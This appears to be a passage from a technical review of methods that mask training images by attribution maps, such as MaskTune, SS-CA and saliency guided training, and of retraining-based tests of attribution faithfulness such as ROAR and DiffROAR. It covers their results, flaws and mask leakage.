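The threshold, two standard deviations above the mean, suits small features, which may be one reason for the modest gain. If a map is 1 over a tenth of the image and 0 elsewhere, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.7 and the mask covers the whole bright region. If the map is 1 over 40 per cent of the image, as it might be for a field of grass, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so the threshold is 1.38. No location reaches it, and the mask hides nothing. In any map, at most a fifth of the values can exceed the threshold. Lower thresholds can hide more, but Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that they removed too much of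 the image.

The method works as intended if the highest-scoring region is a shortcut, or if it is one part of an object that has other recognisable parts. In an example from Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, the network can learn the texture of a cow's skin once the mask covers its head. But a mask that covers the whole animal leaves the label "cow" on a picture of grass. In the hypothetical training set of cows and camels, the best rule for such pictures is to classify them by the ground, so the extra training would teach the shortcut it was meant to remove. Stopping after one epoch limits this harm but does not prevent it.

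On the full ImageNet dataset, which had no planted shortcut, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9 to 78.2 per cent. Accuracy rose from 25 to 80 per cent on missiles and from 44 to 82 per cent on cranes, so losses in other classes must have outweighed these gains. Masking also cannot remove a shortcut that has no specific location, such as a slight shift that one camera adds to every pixel.

As a safeguard, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues keep both the original and the fine-tuned network. They multiply the probabilities that the two networks give to a label and make no prediction when the product is low, so a confident answer requires a high probability from both. When the system left about 5 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, unlabelled, its error rate was 6.5 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent for the best competing method.

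### Searching for regions that change the prediction

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, also hide influential regions, but they find them by search. Their method, Subset-Selected Counterfactual Augmentation (SS-CA), divides an image into regions and picks a rival class at random from the network's other high-scoring labels. For a goose, the rival might be a coot. The search builds a set of regions S one at a time, always adding the region that most increases

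F(S) = λ₁·c(x without S) + λ₂·[1 − g(x without S)] + λ₁·[1 − c(S alone)] + λ₂·g(S alone)

where g is the network's probability for "goose", c is its probability for "coot", and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first two terms are large when removing S moves the prediction from goose to coot. The last two are large when S alone still gets the label "goose". The search therefore favours regions that are close to being both necessary and sufficient. It stops when the prediction changes or after a fixed number of steps.

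During the search, hidden regions are black. The training images use a gentler fill, which in the best-performing version is half a low-frequency copy of the image, a quarter a blurred copy and a quarter a mean colour. An image joins the training set only if the fill reduces the margin (the network's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label) and the network still predicts the true label. These images tend to lie near the boundary between two classes, but on the correct side of it.

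Chen and colleagues say the second check preserves the meaning of the image, but it relies on the network's own prediction. If the fill blurs the bird beyond recognition and the network still predicts "goose" because of the lake, the image can pass the check. If the network relies on the lake alone, blurring the lake may change the prediction, and the check then rejects the image that would have done most to correct the network.

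The training loss is the cross-entropy on the original images plus a small multiple of the cross-entropy on the masked ones. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The best multiple was 0.03. Chen and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with two earlier methods that use class activation maps, a family that includes Grad-CAM. They trained three networks on ImageNet and tested them on ordinary photographs, renditions such as paintings and cartoons, and sketches.

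| Network | Photographs, ordinary → SS-CA (%) | Renditions, ordinary → SS-CA (%) | Sketches, ordinary → SS-CA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.4 → 77.1 | 31.6 → 49.7 | 33.9 → 38.0 |
| Vision transformer | 79.0 → 81.5 | 37.1 → 40.8 | 25.1 → 26.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.0 → 78.9 | 36.8 → 38.4 | 25.7 → 26.8 |

The two earlier methods stayed within 0.3 percentage points of ordinary training in every column. On smaller datasets, SS-CA improved all three networks. It raised ResNet-101's accuracy on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of low-resolution images, from 75.7 to 80.3 per cent.

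Chen and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder and trained only a final layer on top of it, so the network could not learn to detect anything new. The 18-point gain on renditions must have come from giving different weights to features that CLIP already had. The search without the mixed fill raised accuracy on renditions only from 31.6 to 34.8 per cent, and adding the fill raised it to 49.7. The paper's breakdown does not include the mixed fill on randomly chosen regions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on finding the right regions.

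### Hiding the lowest-scoring pixels

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, mask the other end of the ranking. They want less noisy attribution maps, and they aim to keep accuracy where it was. Their method needs no separate first classifier. For each small batch of training images, it computes the gradient of the current network's output with respect to the pixels, replaces the lowest-ranked half of the pixels with random values, and updates the network to reduce

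L = CE(f(x), y) + λ·KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

Here f(x) gives the network's probability for each label, CE is the cross-entropy, and x̃ is the masked image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by summing P·ln(P/Q) over the labels, and is zero when P and Q are identical. Ismail and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

If a network gives a cow photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "camel", the cross-entropy is 0.105. If the masked copy gets 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226, which is most of the loss. Raising the masked copy's probability for "cow" to 0.85 cuts the divergence to 0.011. The easiest way to do this is usually to make the output depend less on the pixels that the mask replaced.

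Accuracy barely changed compared with ordinary training. It went from 99.4 to 99.3 per cent on MNIST, from 92.0 to 91.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6 to 96.9 on photographs of 260 bird species. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 3.3 times as long, because each epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24 and training needed 124 epochs instead of 118.

To evaluate the maps, Ismail and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring pixels of MNIST digits in steps and recorded how fast accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve dropped from 3,360 to 1,818, so accuracy fell much faster. But the two areas come from different networks, and a network that depends on fewer pixels loses accuracy faster when those pixels are deleted, even if its maps rank pixels no better.

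The method is safe only if pixels with low gradients do not matter. But a pixel can have a low gradient and still matter where the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example min(x, 1). Filling that pixel with a random value can change the output, and the loss penalises the change. Training then pushes the network to depend less on the pixel, so a later map could be correct to give it a low score even though the first map was wrong.

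The published algorithm sorts gradients from smallest to largest, so the pixels it hides include those with strongly negative gradients. But Ismail and colleagues themselves describe very negative gradients as a sign of informative pixels. Anyone who implements the method from the formula has to decide whether to rank gradients by absolute value.

A perfectly faithful map can also cause problems. If a classifier identifies cows by the grass, the low-scoring half of the image may contain the cow. Saliency guided training would then penalise any response to the cow and entrench the shortcut, whereas MaskTune is meant to hide the grass. If the classifier already relies on the cow, saliency guided training would weaken its response to the grass, and MaskTune could push it towards relying on the grass. To choose between the two methods, an engineer has to know whether the classifier should use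 the regions that its map highlights.

### Learning the mask together with the classifier

Other methods replace the attribution map with a mask that a second network, or a new part of the classifier, learns to produce during training. *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) adds small modules that switch locations in a convolutional network's feature maps on or off. The modules can learn from the classification loss alone. An optional second loss, (r − τ)², pulls the share of locations left on, r, towards a target τ such as 25 or 35 per cent.

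AIM raised the worst-group accuracy of the ConvNeXt-tiny network on the standard Waterbirds images from 81.6 to 92.7 per cent in its best setting. These figures aren't comparable with MaskTune's, which come from a different network and a corrected dataset. On a harder version, in which all waterbirds in the training images appear against water and all land birds against land, accuracy rose from 39.6 to 78.1 per cent. On the same images, ResNet-101's accuracy rose only from 36.5 to 38.8 per cent, and ResNet-50 did slightly worse with AIM than without it in one of two settings.

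The uneven results make sense, because bird and background predict the training labels equally well in the harder version. The classification loss therefore doesn't favor either one, and any preference for the bird has to come from elsewhere, perhaps the network's earlier training on ImageNet. Alshami and colleagues also say of their masks that "what you see causes what you get". This is true of the feature maps but not quite of the photograph, because a location deep in the network combines information from a wide area of the image. A visible location can therefore carry information from pixels that appear hidden.

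ALIGN, a 2026 method by Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, combines a learned mask with an attribution map. A small network, the masker, produces a mask M for each image, and training alternates between the masker and the classifier. The masker's main loss pushes the following difference towards 1:

f(x·M) − f(x·(1 − M))

Here f is the probability of the true label, so the classifier should be able to predict the label from the visible part of the image but not from the hidden part. Two other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The classifier's loss is lower when its labels are correct and its Grad-CAM map matches the mask. Because the masker learns from the labels, it might also encode them in the outline of the mask.

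Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on VLCS, a combination of four photograph collections, and on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife images from four camera locations. They compared it with six other methods, including saliency guided training, and report that ALIGN was the most accurate on most of the VLCS collections.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, mask the image before it reaches the classifier. A mask generator selects which pixels stay visible, and random noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the image replaces the rest. The loss has five equally weighted terms: classification of the masked image, classification of the full image, similarity between the network's internal representations of the two, smoothness of the mask, and the match between the mask's values and a chosen distribution. Most values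 in that distribution are near 0 or 1, and the mean is about 0.29, so the target leaves a little under a third of the image visible.

Formby and colleagues report accuracy close to an unmasked baseline's on five classification tasks, and better robustness to changes of background. They call the masks causally sufficient explanations. This is a fair description of the masked prediction, since the classifier receives only the visible pixels and noise. It fits the prediction on the full image less well, because the same classifier could base that prediction on other regions. Sufficiency also doesn't imply that the visible region would stay predictive in other settings.

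### Penalising attributions without hiding anything

An approach from 2017 known as "right for the right reasons" leaves the training images intact and adds a penalty to the loss. Someone first marks the part of each image that should matter. With M equal to 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside, and Φᵢ as the attribution score of pixel i, a simple penalty is

λ·Σ (1 − Mᵢ)·|Φᵢ|

which grows with every score outside the region. Here the judgement about what the classifier should use comes from a person, so the method avoids the main gamble in MaskTune and saliency guided training. The marking is expensive, however, and Hong and colleagues warn that automatic segmentation is a poor substitute, with an example in which it picks out the surroundings of dogs instead of the dogs.

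The penalty also constrains the classifier only indirectly, through the map. If Φ is a plain gradient, a network can satisfy the penalty by keeping its output nearly flat close to each training image, while the output still depends on pixels outside the marked region. The map could then show no attribution to the grass in any training image, and the prediction could still change when the grass is replaced. Masking the grass tests the output directly, but only for the fills used in training.

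### Choices that shape the masked images

Anyone who masks training images by attribution has to make at least five choices, and the three main methods make them differently.

| Choice | MaskTune | SS-CA | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class explained | Highest-scoring class | True label against a rival | The network's output |
| Smallest unit | Cell of a coarse map | Region of the image | Single pixel |
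| What to hide | Scores over two standard deviations above the mean | Regions found by search | Lowest 50 per cent |
| Fill | Zero | Mix of low-frequency, blurred and mean content | Random values |
| New maps | None after the first set | At intervals during training | For every batch |

The size of a mask's smallest unit limits how precisely it can separate an object from its surroundings. In many networks, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A mask made of such blocks that is meant to cover the grass around an animal will often cover part of the animal too. Masking single pixels gives sharper edges, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so the grass may remain as recognisable as before if the masked pixels are scattered.

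A fixed share does not account for the size of the object. If a cow fills 80 per cent of a close-up, the background makes up only 20 per cent, so a mask that hides half the image must also hide cow pixels that make up at least 30 per cent of it, however good the ranking is. If the cow fills 5 per cent of a distant shot, the same mask leaves background visible across at least 45 per cent of the image.

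The fill determines how much of the evidence the mask removes. Chen and colleagues avoid black patches and random noise because these can distort the meaning of an image. But a blurred meadow is still green, so if the classifier relies on colour instead of texture, a blurred fill leaves the shortcut in place. A uniform fill removes the colour but creates an unnatural patch whose outline may itself be informative.

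Recomputing the maps matters because a map describes the network that produced it, and training on masked images changes that network. The experiment with two coloured patches shows what happens when masking stops too early, but masking for too long removes the object as well. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest stopping when the network can no longer fit the masked training images. However, they note that large networks can fit random data, so a good fit doesn't prove that useful evidence remains. Accuracy on held-out masked images is a better guide, provided those images come from a setting where the shortcut fails. Otherwise, a network that has gone back to relying on the grass will still score well.

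## What does retraining on masked images reveal about an attribution method?

Masking training images by attribution can also test the attribution maps. If the highest-scoring pixels hold most of the evidence for the label, a new classifier trained without them should do badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) built the Remove and Retrain (ROAR) benchmark on this idea in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Hiding high-scoring regions in MaskTune is meant to improve the classifier, whereas in ROAR a worse classifier counts in favour of the attribution method.

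To run ROAR, an experimenter trains a classifier on the original images and computes an attribution map for every training and test image. She ranks each image's pixels by score and replaces the top share, say 30 per cent, with the mean value of each colour channel. She then trains a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the masked training images and measures its accuracy on the masked test images. She repeats this for several shares and for a random ranking of the pixels. An attribution method does well if accuracy falls clearly further under its ranking than under the random one.

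### Why the classifier has to be trained again

Earlier tests removed pixels and recorded the output of the unchanged classifier. Hooker and colleagues found that such tests don't separate the effect of missing information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68 per cent of clean ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information had survived, but the original network had not been trained on such images.

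So much survives because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When 90 per cent of pixels are removed at random, the chance that a given 7 by 7 block loses all 49 is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6 per cent, so nearly every small patch keeps at least one sample of its colour.

Hooker and colleagues also checked ROAR on artificial data with a known answer. Each example has 16 features and a label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

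Here z, η and ε are random, and a and d are fixed vectors of 16 numbers. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features depend on z. The experimenters fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until 75 per cent of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

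The check favours retraining only if a good ranking is one that orders features by how much information they carry about the label. The twelve uninformative features contain η, the same noise that obscures z in the other four, so a least-squares model can use them as suppressors to cancel that noise. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its mean changes the output only if the feature has some weight. The early drop without retraining was therefore a sign that the original model used the uninformative features. The retrained model didn't need them, because it could cancel η by combining the four informative features.

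### Most methods did worse than random removal

The main experiment started from plain gradients, integrated gradients (with a black baseline and 25 points between the baseline and the image) and guided backpropagation, a variant of gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Hooker and colleagues also squared each method's scores, and combined its scores from 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averages these scores, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance. They counted 18 methods in all and left out SHAP and LIME.

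The experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). Masking at five levels, with each method's top-ranked pixels either removed or kept, produced 540 masked datasets. Five networks were trained on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after the top 90 per cent of pixels were removed. Lower accuracy is better for the attribution method. The Sobel filter, a second control, ranks pixels by how sharply the image changes there and ignores the classifier.

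| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradients | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on integrated gradients | 29.4 | 14.9 | 27.8 |

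All three basic methods left the new network with more usable information than random removal did, except that guided backpropagation left slightly less when only 10 per cent of the pixels were removed. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, reported in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), masks from integrated gradients also failed to hide the main object, which the retrained network could still recognise.

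Noise and squaring worked only in combination. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than random, and squaring a single map did only slightly better. The average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad nearly coincide when a pixel's average score is close to zero, as Hooker and colleagues found for many images. The researchers could not explain why either method succeeded.

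They noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. Pixels missing from a solid hole are harder to infer from their neighbours, so some of the two methods' advantage may come from the shape of the mask rather than from identifying more accurately what the classifier relies on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) tested whether ROAR favours blurred maps. The next section discusses this bias and ROAD, a variant designed to reduce leakage from the mask.

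The setup may also have put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. Its black baseline gives black pixels a score of zero, but ROAR replaced the pixels it removed with the mean colour. ROAR would therefore remove black pixels later than it might have with a mean-colour baseline.

### Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them

Hooker and colleagues also ran the reverse test, Keep and Retrain, which trains a new network on only the top-ranked pixels, so higher accuracy is better. They judged it a poor way to separate methods because the results were close together. On Birdsnap, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, accuracy ranged from 47.8 to 65.4 per cent across the attribution methods in their full table. With the top 90 per cent removed, it ranged from 5.2 to 65.0 per cent. They explain that choosing pixels to preserve is easier than choosing pixels whose loss lowers accuracy most.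 The redundancy of images supports this, since keeping even a random tenth of the pixels in ImageNet photographs yields 63.6 per cent accuracy, which leaves a good method little room to improve.

The narrower range hides a reversal, however. Removing the top 90 per cent is the same as keeping the bottom 10 per cent, so the two tests can be set side by side. These are the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

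| Ranking | Only top 10% visible | Only bottom 10% visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Plain gradients | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients | 63.25 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on gradients | 53.38 | 10.41 |

Integrated gradients failed the removal test but beat the random baseline by almost seven points in the keeping test. VarGrad on gradients was the best of these methods at removal and the worst at keeping. A method does well at removal if its top-ranked pixels cover nearly all the evidence, and well at keeping if a small sample of those pixels is enough for a classifier to learn from. An engineer needs a method that does well at removal to hide an object from the next classifier, and one that does well at keeping to discard the background.

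With integrated gradients, training on either the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked tenth of pixels produced a better network than training on a random tenth, so even the lowest-ranked pixels held useful information.

### Negative scores leave evidence behind

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) trace much of the problem to the sign of the attribution scores. A pixel that counts against the predicted label gets a negative score, so it ranks below pixels that don't matter, and ROAR removes it last. But such a pixel often carries information about the object.

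Suppose that a brown coat is visible in 50 of 100 cow photographs and 60 of 100 camel photographs. A rule based on coat colour alone can classify at most 110 of the 200 images correctly. The classifier uses brown as weak evidence for "camel", so brown pixels get positive attribution scores in camel photographs and negative scores in cow photographs. ROAR then deletes the camels' brown coats and leaves the cows'. A brown coat now appears in 50 cow photographs and no camel photographs, so masking has made coat colour more informative, and a rule based on it can classify 150 images correctly. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result under assumptions about how classes share features. In one of their MNIST examples, the pixels left after masking a "7" form a "1", and in another, those left from a "9" form a "4".

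They retrained networks on three datasets with 90 per cent of the pixels hidden. STL10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but larger images.

| Dataset | Random tenth visible | Bottom tenth by integrated gradients | Top tenth by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
| STL10 | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

The middle column reproduces the poor ROAR result for integrated gradients, and the last column shows that the same maps perform well when the pixels they rank highly are kept instead of removed. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores removes the cause of the poor result. In an illustrative case, this brought the accuracy after removal to 6 per cent below the random level.

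Cai and colleagues also dispute the conclusion about Keep and Retrain. They argue that the original comparison mixed signed methods with squared ones, which made ROAR seem better at separating methods than it is. The criticism is fair, but the sign cannot explain the whole gap in the 2018 results, because squaring a single map gave only a small gain over random.

Their preferred test keeps the top pixels and retrains only the classifier's final layer. It uses a tenth of the training data for a tenth of the usual number of epochs, making it about 100 times faster than full retraining. Integrated gradients ranked first on all three small datasets. On ImageNet, it did well with a ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from random with a Swin transformer, whether the top pixels were kept or removed.

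One argument for the new test is that it ranks methods as theory predicts, with integrated gradients above SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad above plain gradients. This argument is partly circular. If theory were enough to determine which method is best, we wouldn't need the test, and if we choose the test because it agrees with theory, we can't then use it to confirm the theory.

### DiffROAR: comparing the top with the bottom

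Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, combined the keeping and removing tests into one number. Let A be an attribution method, M a network design and k the share of pixels left visible. Their measure is

DiffROAR(A, k) = P(top k) − P(bottom k)

where P is the best accuracy that a network of design M can reach when it trains and is evaluated on images showing only the selected pixels. In practice, they estimated P by retraining, averaged over five runs. A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means that the pixels at the bottom of the ranking are better evidence for the label than those at the top. Applied to the ImageNet figures of Hooker and colleagues at k = 10 per cent, the same subtraction gives 0.9 points for plain gradients, 2.2 for integrated gradients and 52.2 for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients.

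Shah and colleagues applied DiffROAR only to plain gradients, which they ranked by absolute size, so negative attributions cannot explain their results. DiffROAR scores for ordinary networks varied. The score was positive for a simple fully connected network on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and no better than random on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever less than about 40 per cent of the pixels stayed visible.

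DiffROAR was much higher for networks trained to resist attack. Adversarial training replaces the training images with versions altered, within a fixed limit, to cause mistakes. On SVHN, it raised DiffROAR by roughly 10 to 30 points when 10 per cent of the pixels were visible. DiffROAR was positive for these networks at every level of masking on that dataset, and it rose as the limit on alterations was raised. Three other network designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. With 20 per cent of the pixels visible, DiffROAR was between about −5 and 2 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

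The attribution method was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the networks. A gradient map can identify informative pixels well in one classifier but poorly in another with similar inputs and labels. A poor result does not prove that the gradients describe the classifier inaccurately, because they measure how sensitive its output is to each pixel, and a network may be sensitive to pixels that are poor evidence.

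### Evidence that sits in other images

To find out why gradients highlight the wrong pixels, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were relevant to the label. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other holds a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

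Ordinary networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues then made a version of the images with the digit always at the top, and the gradients of ordinary networks stopped highlighting the pattern. They concluded that the gradients had been highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage.

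They also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input is divided into d blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal, which is y times a fixed vector, and the other blocks contain weak noise. The classifier is a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. For noise below 1/(10d), there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same nonzero length on every block in the first half, whichever one holds the signal, and is zero on the rest. They did not prove that every trained network behaves this way, but networks with 10,000 hidden units did in the accompanying experiment.

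For example, suppose an input has five features, one of which is +1 or −1 while the others are 0, and let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅. The sign of f is always the right label. For the input (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), although all the evidence is in x₂. The gradient describes f correctly, because a signal in any other position would also change the output, but it is misleading when read as a description of the evidence in this input.

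With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the input's own value and returns (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which has no leakage. This works only when the irrelevant places are blank. In BlockMNIST they contain a visible pattern, and Shah and colleagues found that maps from integrated gradients highlighted it too, as did those from four other methods, including one that covers parts of the image. Shah and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME.

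Leakage is a particular problem for masking. If an engineer hides the highest-scoring pixels of a BlockMNIST image, much of the mask may cover the pattern and leave part of the digit visible. In the photographs of cows and camels, the corresponding error would be to hide an empty patch of field where cows often stand.

### Attributing a prediction to pixels of training images

A classifier's errors can also come from evidence that appears only in the training set. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for the parts of training images that influenced a prediction on a test image. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for a training image and for the test image. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on one image also lowers the loss on the other. The training image's score is the cosine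 similarity of the gradients, and the attribution map shows how that score changes with each pixel of the training image. They average the maps over noisy copies, as in SmoothGrad.

In one example, they put a red square in the corner of the sheep photographs used to train a sheep-and-cow classifier. The classifier then mistook many sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep in one such test image, but it could not highlight the square because the image didn't contain one. Training feature attribution highlighted the square in the most influential training images.

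To validate the maps, they trained a small network on 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set and held back the rest. For each of 50 test images, they picked the 20 most helpful held-back images, which gave 1,000 pairs. For each pair, they kept only the top-scoring pixels of the held-back image, filled the rest with the dataset mean, took one more training step on the result, and recorded the change in loss on the test image. As a control, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

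With 10 per cent of the pixels kept, the loss fell by 0.156 for the top-scoring pixels and 0.083 for random ones. With 20 per cent kept, it fell by 0.078 for the top-scoring pixels and rose by 0.083 for random ones. The top-scoring pixels' advantage was statistically significant with up to 60 per cent kept. The 95 per cent intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 1,000 pairs built from 50 test images as independent.

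Bacha and George's test takes a single training step on an image that the network had not seen before, although they describe it as masking training images and retraining. The test supports the claim that the marked pixels would help if training continued, but it doesn't show that masking them from the start would have produced a different classifier. It is also similar to the way the attribution maps are made, since both depend on how one training step affects the test loss.

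In a second experiment, Bacha and George did train new networks from scratch. They used a three-class version of CIFAR-10 and increased the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0 to 100 per cent in 17 steps. As the share rose, the networks labelled more ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the highest-scoring training pixels fell inside the patch. This is better evidence that the maps change with what the network has learned, at least for a feature that is small, uniform and always in the same corner.

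### Integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME in these tests

Retraining experiments have covered the three best-known methods unevenly. Integrated gradients appears in most of them, including the ROAR test on CIFAR-100 in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019). The main evidence on Shapley values comes from *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which introduces ViT Shapley, a network that predicts the Shapley values of image patches. *Double Trouble* (2021) includes LIME in a ROAR test, but for text classifiers.

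| Study of image classifiers | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* | Yes | No | No |
| Shah and colleagues, DiffROAR | No | No | No |
| Shah and colleagues, BlockMNIST | Yes | No | No |
| *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* | Yes | Shapley values from a trained network | No |
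| *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* | Yes | No | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Yes | Expected Gradients, in the ImageNet tests only | No |
| Bacha and George | No | No | No |

Gradient SHAP estimates Expected Gradients, which is an average over baselines, so we can infer little about KernelSHAP from results for Expected Gradients. The computation required is one reason for the gaps. ROAR needs a map for every training image, and with 1,000 masked copies per map, LIME would need more than a billion classifier runs for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

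### What a fall in accuracy implies

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, because retraining controls for the unfamiliar look of masked images. But ROAR measures the accuracy of the retrained network, while the attribution map describes the original one, and this mismatch can reverse the test's conclusion about whether the method is faithful.

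ROAR ranks a map higher when the new network trained on the masked images is less accurate, so it can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. Suppose a classifier of cows and camels relies entirely on the ground and is right 90 per cent of the time. If ROAR hides the ground, which a faithful map marks, the new network learns the animals' shapes and reaches, say, 98 per cent. If ROAR instead hides the animal, which an unfaithful map marks, the new network can learn only from the ground and reaches 90 per cent, leaving aside what it could learn from the outline of the mask.

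In this example, the removed pixels were not informative to the original model, although Hooker and colleagues argue that pixels whose removal lowers accuracy very likely were. Their argument assumes that the retrained network learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues name as the main limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but masking changes the training data, and MaskTune works because a network trained on masked images can learn to use other features.

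*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* shows that the best-scoring attribution method can depend on which network is used to measure accuracy. On ImageNette, the experimenters removed patches in order of attribution and measured the accuracy of the original classifier, which they had already fine-tuned to cope with missing patches. Accuracy fell fastest under ViT Shapley's ranking, both for this classifier and for a separate network trained on images with missing patches. When they retrained on images masked using each method's own maps, as in ROAR, several other methods overtook ViT Shapley. The paper attributes this mainly to clues in the positions of the missing patches, which the next section discusses.

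Redundant features can hide real reliance even when the maps are perfect. If the original classifier uses only the cow's head, a faithful map scores both the hindquarters and the grass zero. ROAR removes the head, the retrained network learns to use the hindquarters instead, and accuracy barely falls. Hooker and colleagues remove pixels at several levels because they expect a sharp drop in accuracy to reveal such cases once the last redundant feature is gone. But the hindquarters may not be removed until almost everything else has been, and by then the curve looks like that of a bad map. For models that ignore some of their inputs, Hooker and colleagues recommend computing new maps after every round of retraining. They considered this unnecessary for deep networks, but MaskTune's experiment with two planted patches suggests that deep networks can ignore a redundant feature too.

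Retraining only the final layer, as Cai and colleagues propose, limits this problem because the rest of the network cannot learn to detect new features. The problem remains to some extent because the final layer can still give more weight to features that the original classifier detected but hardly used.

ROAR most directly measures how much information about the label remains for a new network to learn. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly treats it as an indicator of the key features of the dataset more than of a particular model. Information about the label need not be causal evidence. If every photograph of a cow carries a watermark and the animals are hard to tell apart, removing the watermark will greatly lower accuracy, even though the watermark has no effect on whether the animal is a cow. Removing a suppressor can also lower accuracy.

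The test images in ROAR come from the same setting as the training images, so a shortcut stays predictive throughout. If the retrained networks were instead tested on images with half of each species on grass, the network that learned from the ground would fall from 90 per cent accuracy to 50, while the one that learned from the animals' shapes could stay near 98. This would show that the animal is the more stable evidence, but the retrained networks would score the same whether the original classifier had relied on the ground or the animal.

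## Can the mask itself give away the label?

Retraining on masked images lets a network adapt to them, but the network can also learn from the masks themselves. Suppose an attribution map marks a bird exactly and an engineer paints the marked pixels grey. The grey patch still has the bird's outline. If every bird photograph in the new training set contains such a patch, a new network can learn to associate a bird-shaped patch with the label "bird", and the same rule will work on the masked test images. In mask leakage, the shape or position of the mask carries information about the label that the visible pixels may not contain.

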